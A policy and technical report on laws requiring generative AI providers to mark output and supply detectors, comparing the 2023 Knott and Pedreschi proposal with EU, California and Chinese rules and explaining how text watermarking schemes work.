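# Requiring AI developers to supply detection tools: can the duty survive commercial and state competition?

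## The proposed duty and the competition it faces

A detection duty is a legal obligation on the developer of a generative AI system to make the system's output detectable, to supply a tool that detects it, or both. The systems it covers run on foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data that can generate text, images, audio or video for many purposes. ChatGPT and Midjourney were the standard examples of such systems when the idea of a detection duty took shape in 2023. People copy their output into essays, business reports, news sites and social media posts, where readers often have no way of knowing that a machine made it.

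The most demanding form of the duty comes from a group of academics that includes the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their July report for the Global Partnership on AI (an international body of governments and experts), *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023), proposed that no developer should release a new state-of-the-art model until it had demonstrated a tool that reliably detects the model's output. After release, the developer would have to let the public use the tool free of charge. In October, the same group's *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) extended the rule to any foundation model intended for public use. It exempted models built for one client if their output stays inside that company. It also put no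 duty on the many firms that build products on someone else's model, since the underlying model's detector would still work on those products' output.

Weaker versions of the duty are now law. The European Union has required developers to mark AI output and make it detectable since 2 August 2026 (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). California requires disclosures in the output and a publicly accessible detection tool (*AI Watermarking*, 2026).

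In this report, a provider is the organisation that develops a generative AI system and puts it on the market. A detector is a tool that estimates whether a given provider's model produced or altered an item of content, though commercial products such as Pangram look for text from any model. A release condition is a requirement that a provider must meet before it may offer a model to the public. Breaching an ordinary duty, by contrast, usually leads to a penalty after the product is already on sale.

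Measuring how good a detector is requires two numbers. The detection rate is the share of marked or machine-made items that it correctly flags. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked or human-made items that it wrongly flags. The two rates rise and fall together, as Jabarian and Imas (2025) explain in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. A detector gives each text a score, and its operator picks a threshold above which a text counts as AI-generated. With a higher threshold, the detector wrongly flags fewer human-written texts but also misses more machine-written ones. A provider can therefore reach almost any detection rate by lowering the threshold, if nobody checks the false positive rate.

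### Why the duty falls on the provider

Knott and colleagues begin their argument with readers' need to know whether a model wrote a text. A teacher marking an essay wants to know how far the student has engaged with the material, and the answer changes if a model wrote it. An employer wants to know how closely a contractor oversaw a report. A content moderator wants to know whether a post belongs to a mass campaign, and a patient wants to know whether anyone checked the advice for errors. Knott and colleagues say plainly that human writing is often no better than a model's, and their argument doesn't assume that it is.

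In July the group relied partly on a general right to know whether a person or a machine produced what one reads. By October they preferred a more modest claim, modelled on food labelling: consumers have no universal right to know what is in their food, but for particular products their need is strong enough to justify the cost of telling them. That claim is easier to defend, but it still has to justify a rule for every public model from needs that arise in classrooms and clinics. The best reply is probably that one detector serves all these settings, and people can ignore it where origin is unimportant.

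Detection tools complement rules that require whoever spreads AI content to label it. The draft EU AI Act of the time already required such labels for deepfakes, and a California law already required some bots to identify themselves. But text leaves the chat window without a label, and the people with most to hide are the least likely to add one. Scientific publishing gives a fair test, since journals and conferences ask authors to disclose their use of AI. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, cite an estimate that models had altered at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and conclude that researchers probably use AI more often than they disclose it. Such policies rely on honesty, as Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) point out in *SnapJudge*, and nobody can enforce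 them without accurate detection.

The last and most important step in the argument is technical. A detector that works from the content alone looks for differences between human and machine output, and there are fewer to find as models improve. Knott and colleagues therefore inferred that a reliable detector would need a generator built to support detection, for instance one that hides a pattern in its output. Only the provider can build the generator that way, so the provider should be responsible.

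Evidence from image detection supports this. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, tested twenty detectors on ten image generators released between December 2022 and May 2026. The best detector available when each generator came out was 99.5% accurate on the 2022 generators but 76% accurate on those from 2026, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers made tiny adversarial changes to the pixels, the accuracy of all twenty detectors fell below 2%.

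The prediction has fared worse for text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, pooled documents from 24 public datasets and found that Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-generated ones while flagging none of the 9,687 human ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model with no special training for detection, also caught 97% and wrongly flagged one human document. Across 61 models, detection skill correlated closely with general capability. The 2023 prediction accounted for improvements in generators, but the same improvements have evidently made detectors better too.

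Providers may still be needed, because detectors can fail on new models. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts that predate ChatGPT, then trained detectors on the results, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1%. Detectors trained on rewrites from the version being tested caught a median of 99.9% of them. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier versions caught more than 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Pangram, a detector already in use, has had the same problem. According to *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), it classified 66% of GPT-5.4's abstracts as fully human shortly after that model came out, and improved markedly after an update in May.

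So content-only detection of text breaks at certain releases and is mostly repaired by retraining, rather than fading steadily as the 2023 argument implied. Unfamiliar kinds of writing also break it, and retraining helps there too. Huang and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught only 36% of AI-written mathematical proofs in source-code form, while detectors they trained on such material caught over 90% with one false flag per thousand.

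This changes the case for a release condition but does not defeat it. Someone needs samples of a new model's output before the public has them, and only the provider or someone it gives access to can get them. The strongest reason for the duty may now be this need for early access in the case of text. The original reason, that content alone will not be enough for detection, still looks sound for images.

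### OpenAI's withdrawn classifier

When the group wrote, the obvious example of content-only detection was a failure. On 31 January 2023 OpenAI released a free tool for telling human-written from AI-written text. It had trained the tool on pairs of human and machine texts on the same topics, with the machine texts coming from several organisations' models. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a deliberately hard set of English texts, the tool detected 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones.

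At those rates, if a teacher ran the tool on 100 essays, 80 written by students and 20 by a model, it would flag about five of the model's essays and about seven of the students', so more than half of the accusations would be false. At the rates that Desai and colleagues report, the same teacher would catch nineteen of the model's twenty essays and accuse about one honest student in ten thousand. Those rates come from different and probably easier texts, so the comparison is loose.

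OpenAI called its classifier very unreliable below 1,000 characters, recommended it only for English, and warned that it did badly on code and that people could edit text to evade it. Some text is undetectable in principle because it is the same whoever writes it, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, citing its low accuracy.

The episode shows that the maker of the leading text generator could not, at that date, reliably recognise machine text by inspection. It doesn't show that a provider could not meet the proposed duty, because OpenAI's tool was meant to detect text from every company's models, a harder task than recognising text from one's own, and had no mark or record to look for. The episode also shows the weakness of a release condition alone. ChatGPT stayed on the market after OpenAI withdrew the classifier, and a one-time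 test at launch gives a regulator no way to act if a detector fails six months later. The regulator would then have to rely on the group's further demand that the tool remain available to the public.

### An objective in place of a method

Knott and colleagues ask legislators to require "a reliable detection mechanism" without specifying a technique. They list several possibilities. A provider could watermark its output by placing a hidden statistical pattern in the content as the model generates it. It could also detect the output from statistical traces that the model leaves without a watermark. Or it could keep a private log of everything the model produces and use a plagiarism checker to compare content against the log, an option they thought deserved more attention.

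Their reason is that a law prescribing watermarks would still require them after someone had found an easy way to remove them, and it would give providers no credit for inventing something better. They contrasted their rule with the voluntary promise that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, which covered watermarks in audio and images but not text. A company can keep a promise to watermark by using a mark that hardly survives copying, but that mark would not satisfy a requirement of reliable detection.

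This flexibility means that somebody has to measure how well the detector works. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a watermark is present, but "reliable" has no testable meaning until someone sets the acceptable error rates, the test material and the attacks that the detector must withstand.

### What the authors left open

Knott and colleagues give no figures for acceptable error rates. They would leave these to those who interpret the law, because the acceptable levels will shift as methods improve. They insist only that the detector be tested on human and AI content it has not seen in training.

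They also want a single public tool that queries the detectors of all the widely used models, since a reader rarely knows which model to suspect. They do not decide who would run it, and the tool could be unusable even if each provider's detector passed its own test comfortably. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran their 23 detectors side by side, each with a false positive rate of about 1%, the combination flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Setting the thresholds jointly brought the false flags back down, but the combined screen then missed one in six of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

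The group discuss cost briefly. They suggest that advertising could pay for the free service, small firms could build on open-source detectors, and states might fund research. They also ask readers to compare the expense with that of having no detector. As a rough indication of scale at current prices, Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents, averaging about 750 words each, at $376 with Pangram 4.1 and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

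The duty is harder to apply to open-source models, because their copies spread beyond the developer's control. Knott and colleagues observe that most open-source models descend from a small number of well-known core models, so a licence requiring each modified version to keep its detection support would cover many of them. They concede that state-sponsored groups and others who mean harm would ignore the licence, and they leave such cases to ordinary policing.

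Finally, they treated evasion as a permanent problem and expected each new detection method to prompt new attacks. Paraphrasing software already defeated many watermarks in 2023, though the log-based method held up better. They did not promise a perfect system, but proposed that the law require a detector that is reliable "in the current adversarial context".

### Detectors, safety tests and competition

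A detector tests whether a particular model produced an item of content. The other checks that a developer may run before release examine the model itself, such as whether it produces offensive material, treats groups of people unfairly or gets facts wrong. Knott and colleagues present the detector as one of several such safety processes, and they cite a precedent in which detection and pre-release checks were closely linked. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages between February and November, while it and outside partners studied the risks. Much of that work was on detection. Custom-built classifiers reached about 95% accuracy on texts of around 200 words, but as little as 74% on some specialised versions of the model. OpenAI did not repeat the staged process for GPT-3 or its successors.

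The July report does not establish that competition caused the change. Still, evidence on whether rivalry erodes safety tests is relevant to the detection duty, because a company in a hurry has the same motive to cut safety tests and detection tools. The analogy is limited because customers may well notice and resent a mark in what they are paying for, while they never see a skipped test.

The first pressure on the duty is that customers may leave a provider that marks its output for one that does not. According to Nemecek and colleagues, the business press reported that users were cancelling subscriptions in protest after Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its new Claude models would watermark all their text. Within a week, a program that claimed to remove the watermark collected more than ten thousand endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub, although nobody had published evidence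 that it worked. OpenAI had built its own text watermark by 2024 and chosen not to release it. Reports of cancellations do not show how many people left or whether they stayed away, but the fear of losing customers can be enough to make a provider hesitate.

The second pressure comes from governments, which may relax the duty, postpone it or enforce it leniently to help their own industry against foreign rivals. Knott and colleagues recognised this risk in 2023. They thought an international agreement would be the best way to establish the rule, and pointed to nuclear safeguards and the ban on human cloning as signs that such agreements can work, but acknowledged that a fully international agreement would be hard to reach. They also hoped commercial rivalry would help, since companies that must supply detectors would have to compete to make good ones.

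A year later the group was more hopeful. In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) expected a "Brussels effect", in which large companies build detection into their generators to satisfy the EU and then ship the same generators everywhere. Results from the first months under the EU rules are mixed. Anthropic applies its watermark to every new Claude model and gives users no way to switch it off. OpenAI's watermark operates only in the EU or where a customer opts in, according to an updated version of *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025).

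## Writing the duty into law

No legislature has enacted the rule that Knott and colleagues proposed in 2023, though the EU, California and China have each written narrower ones. Drafters of such a law must decide which providers and media to cover, whether to require a mark, a detector or both, whether providers must comply before release, how reliable the result must be, and who may use the detector for free.

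Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that their systems' outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set out how authorities should interpret the article. They appeared thirteen days before the duty took effect and are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) lists measures that providers can sign up to in order to show that they comply. Dino Pedreschi, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, was a vice-chair of the group that wrote the Code's rules for providers.

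The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), passed as SB 942 and amended in 2025 by AB 853, requires large providers to "make available an AI detection tool at no cost to the user". It has applied since 2 August 2026. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, rely on a visible label where the content could mislead the public and a hidden label in the file's metadata.

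| | 2023 proposal | EU, Article 50(2) | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | Developers of any foundation model meant for public use | Anyone placing a generative AI system on the EU market, whatever their size | Producers of public systems with over 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | Online services that generate content for the public |
| Media | All | Audio, image, video, text | Image, video, audio | Text, image, audio, video, virtual scenes |
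| Mark | Provider's choice of method | Machine-readable mark | Hidden mark, plus a visible one if the user wants it | Visible label and metadata label; watermark encouraged |
| Detector | Yes | Output must be "detectable"; the guidelines add that means of detection must be available | Yes | None from the provider; platforms look for labels |
| Timing | Demonstration before release | Compliance by market launch, without prior approval | Once the system passes the user threshold | Labelling documents form part of official filings |
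| Reliability | "Reliable", with no figure | Four quality requirements, with no figure | No accuracy level | No accuracy level |
| Access | Free to the public | No rule on price in the Act; free under the Code, with exceptions | Free to the public | No provider detector |

### Which providers

California's threshold of a million users spares start-ups the expense of running a public detector. The rule probably still covers most of the AI content that people encounter, since a few services have most of the users. But a small service can do a lot of harm. A voice-cloning tool with 20,000 customers, some of them fraudsters, would be exempt.

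Article 50(2) has no size threshold. It covers free and paid systems, open-source systems, and foreign providers who sell in the EU or whose output people use there, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable. The Code also uses the figure of one million users, but only to allow a smaller provider with high running costs to charge very heavy users of its detector.

A drafter must also decide whether to place the duty on the company that trains the model or the one that sells the product. Knott and colleagues chose the model's developer. In the EU, Article 50(2) binds the provider of an AI *system*, such as a chatbot or image generator. It does not cover a company that supplies only the underlying model, though the European Commission encourages such companies to build in marking. A product maker may rely on its supplier's mark but stays responsible if the mark is inadequate.

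The EU's choice gives the authorities someone to pursue for each product on sale. It also leaves small product makers dependent on their suppliers, particularly for text, where the usual watermark has to be added while the model generates the output. California addresses part of this problem through licensing contracts. A large provider that licenses out its system must require the licensee to keep the marking capability, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has disabled it.

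### Which media and which edits

California's law includes text in its definition of generative AI, but its clauses on marks and detectors cover only images, video and audio. A chatbot with a hundred million users is therefore a covered system, but its provider does not have to mark the chatbot's text or help anyone detect it.

The case for leaving text out of the law is decent. Plain text cannot carry metadata, its watermarks are weaker, and a false flag can lead to a student losing a degree. A provider's cooperation also probably adds more for images, where content-only detection is weaker. But the teachers, employers and patients whose needs justified the duty are mostly reading text, and text detectors still need the provider's help when a new model comes out. Omitting text makes the law easier to comply with but leaves much of the duty's original purpose unmet.

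The EU rule covers text, but the European Commission exempts some of it. Single words, captions and interface labels need no mark, nor does source code, even with comments in ordinary language. Messages that pass only between machines are also exempt. Internal technical documents can be exempt too, but only if a limited group of professionals will see them and the company has safeguards to keep them from getting out. This last exemption resembles the 2023 exemption for models built for a single client.

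The exemption for "an assistive function for standard editing" is likely to cause the most argument. The guidelines define standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new, and the test is whether a change affects the content's meaning, style or intent. Spelling correction, light polishing, translation, cropping, colourising an old photograph and blurring faces are exempt. Summaries, replaced faces, speech synthesised in a real person's voice, and rewrites that alter style, structure and meaning need a mark. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the EU texts, instead lists translations and blurred faces among the edits that are not exempt, so companies should check the guidelines themselves.

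A general chatbot does all of these things, sometimes in one conversation, and the exemption applies to each output separately. Its provider must either decide each time whether the chatbot polished the text or rewrote it, or mark everything. If it marks everything, a student who asked only for help with commas may hand in an essay that a detector flags as AI-generated.

The translation exemption creates a different difficulty, because someone who wants to remove a watermark can use a translation tool whose provider has no duty to add a new one. Bontcheva and colleagues include "translation cycles", in which someone translates a text into another language and back, among the alterations that a mark should survive.

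### A mark, a detector or both

Officials can easily check compliance with a duty to mark by generating a few files and looking for the mark. But a hidden mark is useless to readers who can't detect it. China therefore requires platforms to check uploaded files for the metadata label and show users a notice when they find one. From January 2027, California will similarly require large platforms to look for standard provenance data and display what they find.

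By contrast, the 2023 proposal called only for a working detector, using any method. California requires both a hidden mark and a detector. The mark must convey the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The provider's own detector must be able to find the mark and show the user any of this data that does not identify a person.

The EU's wording is less direct. It requires output to be "detectable", which does not obviously require the provider to supply a detector, and the explicit promise to make one available appears in a voluntary Code. The European Commission closes most of this gap by reading Article 50(2) as two linked duties and stating that marking without available means of detection does not comply. If the courts accept that reading, every provider in scope must ensure that some detector exists, whether or not it signs the Code.

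The Code mainly adds terms of supply, including the price. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the Code imposes no obligations beyond those in the Act. That is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement that the detector be free, because Article 50(2) does not mention price. A provider that declines to sign could argue that it may charge, but it would still have to justify its approach to the authorities, who expect non-signatories to compare their own measures with the Code's. The Code is therefore likely to influence even companies that never sign it.

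### What the Code asks of providers

Measures that use "will" are mandatory for signatories, while those that use "encouraged" or "may" are voluntary.

The mandatory marking has two layers for images, audio, video and what the Code calls containerised text (text inside a file such as a PDF or Word document). One layer is digitally signed metadata recording that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The other is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself, which can survive when a website strips the metadata. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, has nowhere to put metadata and needs only the watermark. If a user copies a paragraph from a marked Word file into an email, only the watermark can go with it.

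The watermark requirement applies only to texts of at least 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 150 words of English. Bontcheva and colleagues say current techniques can watermark texts of that length with "at least a basic level of reliability", and they expect the minimum to fall as methods improve. For now, it excludes most social media posts and product reviews. The Act's own exclusion, as the Commission reads it, is much narrower, so a 100-word review still counts as text under Article 50(2) even though a signatory need not watermark it.

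Signatories must also supply a detector for each kind of mark they use, as a public specification, software or an online service. The result must identify the kind of mark found, and users must be able to download a signed record of it. A signatory may retire a detector only if the replacement is at least as good and can read the old marks. If such a rule had applied in July 2023, OpenAI could not have withdrawn its classifier without replacing it. A company that closes down must hand its detector to the authorities.

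Signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They may adopt a common query interface, put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content to indicate which detector to use, join a shared detector, or use a comparable method. The second draft of the Code required a publicly readable watermark for audio, images and video, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields, but the watermark is now one option among several. The single public tool that Knott and colleagues wanted may still emerge, but the Code does not guarantee it.

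The voluntary measures include richer provenance data, a button for adding a visible label, and detection from content alone. The Code's drafters judged content-only detection too immature to meet the Act's requirements. Their judgment fits the evidence on images better than it fits the results Desai and colleagues report for text.

Logging is voluntary too. The first draft required it "where necessary", but the final version makes it a supplement that cannot satisfy the Act alone. The 2023 proposal would have accepted a reliable log-based detector. The Code cites privacy, security, scale and cost, which are real objections to storing everything a chatbot writes. But it also removes some of the freedom to choose a method that the 2023 group considered essential. Signatories can still use other techniques if they can prove them at least as good as the prescribed layers.

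### Before or after release

As written, the EU rule looks much like the release condition the 2023 group proposed. Providers must meet their obligations before placing a system on the market, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and signatories promise to test their marks and detectors before then and regularly afterwards.

No outsider has to see the test results before release. The provider runs the tests, judges the results against its own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and gives its documentation to an authority on a reasoned request. Article 50(2) makes it unlawful to launch without complying, and in that sense is a release condition, but it does not require the prior demonstration that gave the 2023 proposal its force. The condition did not apply to systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, whose providers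 could keep selling them and had until 2 December to comply.

California's duty cannot be a condition for releasing a new service, because it applies only once a service has enough users, and a new service starts with none. A company that puts a new model into a product with millions of users probably has to comply from launch, though even then the state does not approve anything in advance.

China comes closest to requiring official approval before release. Influential services offered to the public must complete algorithm filing and a security assessment before launch, and providers must submit material on their labelling during these procedures. Officials examine the labels, but providers do not have to demonstrate a detector. The same procedures let officials vet a service's political content, which is a reason to be cautious about giving any government a general power to hold back releases.

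Checking a model before launch has two advantages. The regulator has the most bargaining power while the company is waiting to launch, and nobody can mark content once millions of copies are in circulation. The disadvantages are that it delays launches and requires a regulator with enough staff to test every new model.

Among these texts, the closest match to the 2023 rule is a recommendation by Bontcheva and colleagues that companies supplying models provide detection mechanisms "prior to the model's placement on the market". None of the laws requires providers to give independent detector makers samples of a new model's output before release, although such samples may be the most useful early help for detecting text.

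### How reliable the detector must be

The second sentence of Article 50(2) requires technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is ...". The European Commission interprets reliability as accuracy under normal conditions, and robustness as accuracy after ordinary alterations or deliberate attack. Effectiveness means that people can use the solution to recognise AI content. Interoperability means that different providers' tools work together.

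The phrase about feasibility qualifies these four requirements, not the basic duty in the previous sentence to make output marked and detectable. The guidelines do, however, allow some live content in games and virtual reality to go unmarked where marking is not feasible. A solution is feasible if a provider could implement it with technology available now, so nobody has to use a method that is still in development. The test is objective, so a company cannot use a lack of engineers as an excuse. Cost is a separate consideration under the Act, and it carries most weight where marking would be of little benefit to readers.

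Providers must also keep up with the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the guidelines take to mean accepted good practice, not the latest experimental research. This lets the standard rise without a new law. It also gives the industry some control over its own obligations, since a method that companies develop but never deploy is unlikely to become accepted practice. OpenAI, for example, has developed a text watermark but not released it.

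None of the texts sets a numerical standard for detector accuracy. Signatories to the Code must show "low error rates" on varied samples, including content that their own system did not produce, and must test again after alterations such as compression, cropping and paraphrasing. California sets no accuracy level, but a provider must collect users' feedback on how well the detector works and consider it in any attempt to improve the detector.

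If the law set a numerical threshold for reliability, providers would know whether they had passed, and courts would not have to choose between experts on what "reliable" means. A threshold would also stop a company from gaining an advantage over its rivals with a cheap detector that barely works. But a threshold that suits images may be unattainable for 200 tokens of text, legislatures revise statutes slowly, and a company that knows the test can design its detector to pass it.

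A usable clause would need to set a maximum false positive rate and a minimum detection rate that tools must reach within that limit, and to describe the content and alterations in the test. If people check a million human-written documents, a false positive limit of 1% permits 10,000 false flags, while a limit of 0.01% permits 100.

The best compromise may be for legislators to limit the rate of false accusations and for a standards body to set the required detection rate. How many false accusations a society will tolerate is a political question. The detection rate that providers can achieve within that limit depends on technology, so the standards body could revise the requirement as methods improve.

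In the EU, figures could still come from technical standards, benchmarks endorsed by the Commission's AI Office, or the Code's review, which is due at least every two years. The Commission could have imposed common rules directly if the Code had proved inadequate, but both the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate.

### Free to whom

California requires providers to offer a public tool that accepts uploads and web links. They may restrict access only in response to "demonstrable risks" to their system's security or integrity. The Code also makes free public access the norm. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups get unlimited free use even where a small provider may charge others.

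The main argument for opening the detector to everyone is that the duty is meant to help whoever reads a suspicious item. But an open detector lets an attacker keep editing a text until the watermark disappears, and an inexperienced user may treat a weak result as proof. Because of these concerns, the Code lets signatories limit the watermark detector for free-form text to verified experts until more reliable methods become standard. A teacher might get access through a school, since the list of experts includes educational organisations, but a patient wondering whether a chatbot wrote a page of medical advice would have no similar way to get it.

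## Choosing how to make output detectable

The EU's Code requires signatories to use watermarks and signed metadata, but it doesn't specify which watermark. Text is the hardest output to watermark because a sentence has only its words, while a picture has millions of pixels that can all change slightly without anyone noticing. A text watermark therefore has to be a pattern in the model's choice of words.

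### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes one token at a time. It uses the text so far to calculate a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has at least 50,000 entries, and converts these scores into probabilities. The software around the model then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and". The next word is likely to be "overcast" or "grey" but not "sugary", and a random number determines which of the likely words appears.

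Entropy measures how much each step leaves to chance. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. Two equally likely words give 1 bit. If one word has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. If one word is certain, the entropy is zero.

The main text watermarks all work by changing how each token is sampled, so the provider doesn't have to retrain the model. The software computes random-looking numbers from a secret key and the last few tokens, and these numbers influence which token comes next. Anyone with the key can later recompute the numbers for a suspicious text and check whether its words match them more often than chance would predict. The check takes little computation because it doesn't involve running the model.

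### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed the scheme that is easiest to follow, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each new token, the software uses a hash function to turn the previous token into a number, then uses that number to split the vocabulary randomly into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a share γ (gamma) of the vocabulary, often a half. In the strict version, the model may use only green tokens. If γ is a half, someone who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens about half the time, so their chance of writing 16 in a row is about 1 in 65,536.

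The strict version damages the text. "Obama" is the obvious next word after "Barack", but it will be red half the time. A softer version therefore adds a fixed amount δ (delta) to the logit of every green token. With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If a green word and a red word were equally likely, the green one now appears 88% of the time. If the model gave a red word a 99% probability, that word still appears at least 93% of the time. The change mostly affects choices that matter little, but raising the chance of a wrong word from 1% to as much as 7% is a real loss in a sum or a drug dose.

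To test a text of T tokens, the detector counts the green ones, G, and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. With γ = 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would have 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. A text of that length with 120 green tokens therefore has z = 20/7.07 = 2.83, and about one unmarked text in 430 would score that high. A text with 240 green tokens out of 400 has the same 60% green share, but z = 40/10 = 4.0, a score that only about one unmarked text in 30,000 would reach. With a threshold just below 4, the detector misses the shorter text and flags the longer one.

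| Tokens | z if 60% are green | z if 55% are green |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 400 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,600 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

For a given green share, z grows with the square root of the text's length, so a mark half as strong needs a text four times as long to reach the same z. The formula also assumes that each token is independent evidence, so a well-designed detector counts a repeated phrase only once. Otherwise, a human text could be flagged as AI-generated because it repeats a phrase that happens to be green.

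### Gumbel-max and tournament sampling

Green lists change the model's probabilities, so a stronger mark makes the text worse. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a way to avoid this, now known as Gumbel-max. As Sander, Chang and colleagues explain in *TextSeal* (2026), the key and the last few tokens determine a number R between 0 and 1 for every candidate word. A word to which the model gives probability p scores R^(1/p), and the model picks the word with the highest score.

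Suppose that "grey" has a probability of 80% and "overcast" 20%, and that their numbers are 0.5 and 0.9. Then "grey" scores 0.5^1.25 = 0.42 and "overcast" scores 0.9^5 = 0.59, so the model writes "overcast". Over all possible keys, "grey" is still chosen exactly 80% of the time. Researchers call such a scheme distortion-free because no word becomes more or less likely on average.

The winning token tends to have a high R, so the detector scores each token as −ln(1 − R) and adds up the scores. In unmarked text the average score is 1 per token and the distribution of the total is known exactly, so the provider can calculate the threshold for any false positive rate it wants. In marked text the average depends on how much choice the model had. It is 1.5 when the model chose between two equally likely tokens, about 2.9 when it chose among ten, and 1, the same as in unmarked text, when only one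 token was possible.

The drawback is that the key removes all randomness. The same prompt always produces the same answer, so a user who asks for another version gets the first one again. Text can also get stuck in a loop, because a repeated phrase produces the same numbers and so the same next word.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text keeps some randomness. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a knockout tournament between candidate words. The key and the last four tokens define a series of scoring functions, each giving every word in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. For a three-round tournament, the software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, sometimes drawing the same word more than once. It pairs them at random, and the candidate in each pair with the higher score under the first function advances,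 with ties broken at random. The second function decides the next round and the third decides the final, whose winner becomes the next word.

If two words are equally likely and only one of them scores 1, that word wins a match three times in four, because it loses only when both entrants are copies of the other word. The key is equally likely to give the 1 to either word, so on average each still appears half the time. Matches between more than two entrants would make the mark stronger but would distort the text. The detector averages the scores across all words and rounds, and the average is higher for marked text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Each round uses up some of the entropy, so later rounds add less evidence.

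To prevent the loops that affect Gumbel-max, the software can leave a word unmarked when the preceding four tokens have already occurred in the same answer. Google tried SynthID-Text on live traffic and found no loss of quality in users' feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses.

### textGrain's entropy budget

OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, sets an explicit limit on how much of the model's entropy the key may use up. Xiang Li, first author on OpenAI's technical paper, gives a simplified example in a China Science Daily interview, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). The model is completing "The weather today is very…" and gives "warm" and "cold" 50% each. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Over all the keys the two words remain equally likely, but any one key favors one of them, and a detector can look for that tilt.

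The tilt makes the choice less random. An even choice has 1 bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has 0.88, so the key has used up about 12% of the randomness. Gumbel-max would have used up all of it. In textGrain, the provider sets this fraction, called β (beta), in advance. With β = 0 there is no watermark, and a higher β gives the key more influence.

The real scheme has to do this for a whole vocabulary. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) describes how. The software uses the key to sort the vocabulary into blocks and to fill a table with random-looking numbers, with one row for each block and a fixed number of columns. It then spreads each block's probability across the columns, putting as much as it can into the cells with high numbers. Each column must receive the same total, and the dependence between block and column, measured as relative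 entropy, must not exceed βH. This is an optimal transport problem, like finding the best way to ship goods from several factories to several shops. The software then uses the key to select one column, and draws a block from that column and a word from that block, with fresh randomness for each draw. The detector rebuilds the table and adds up scores for the cells that the text's words fall into, much as it would for Gumbel-max.

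The service must solve the optimal transport problem after the model produces its probabilities and before it starts on the next token, which slows the response. In *TextSeal2* (2026), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta report a delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds per token in their own implementation, and 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds in a minimal one. That adds 0.1 to 1.5 seconds to a 500-token answer. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also show mathematically that heavy editing hides textGrain sooner than it hides Gumbel-max.

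Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free watermarking scheme can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy it removes. A provider that wants a stronger mark in a text of a given length must therefore accept more repetitive answers. These schemes differ in how close they come to the limit and how well they fit the software that serves the model.

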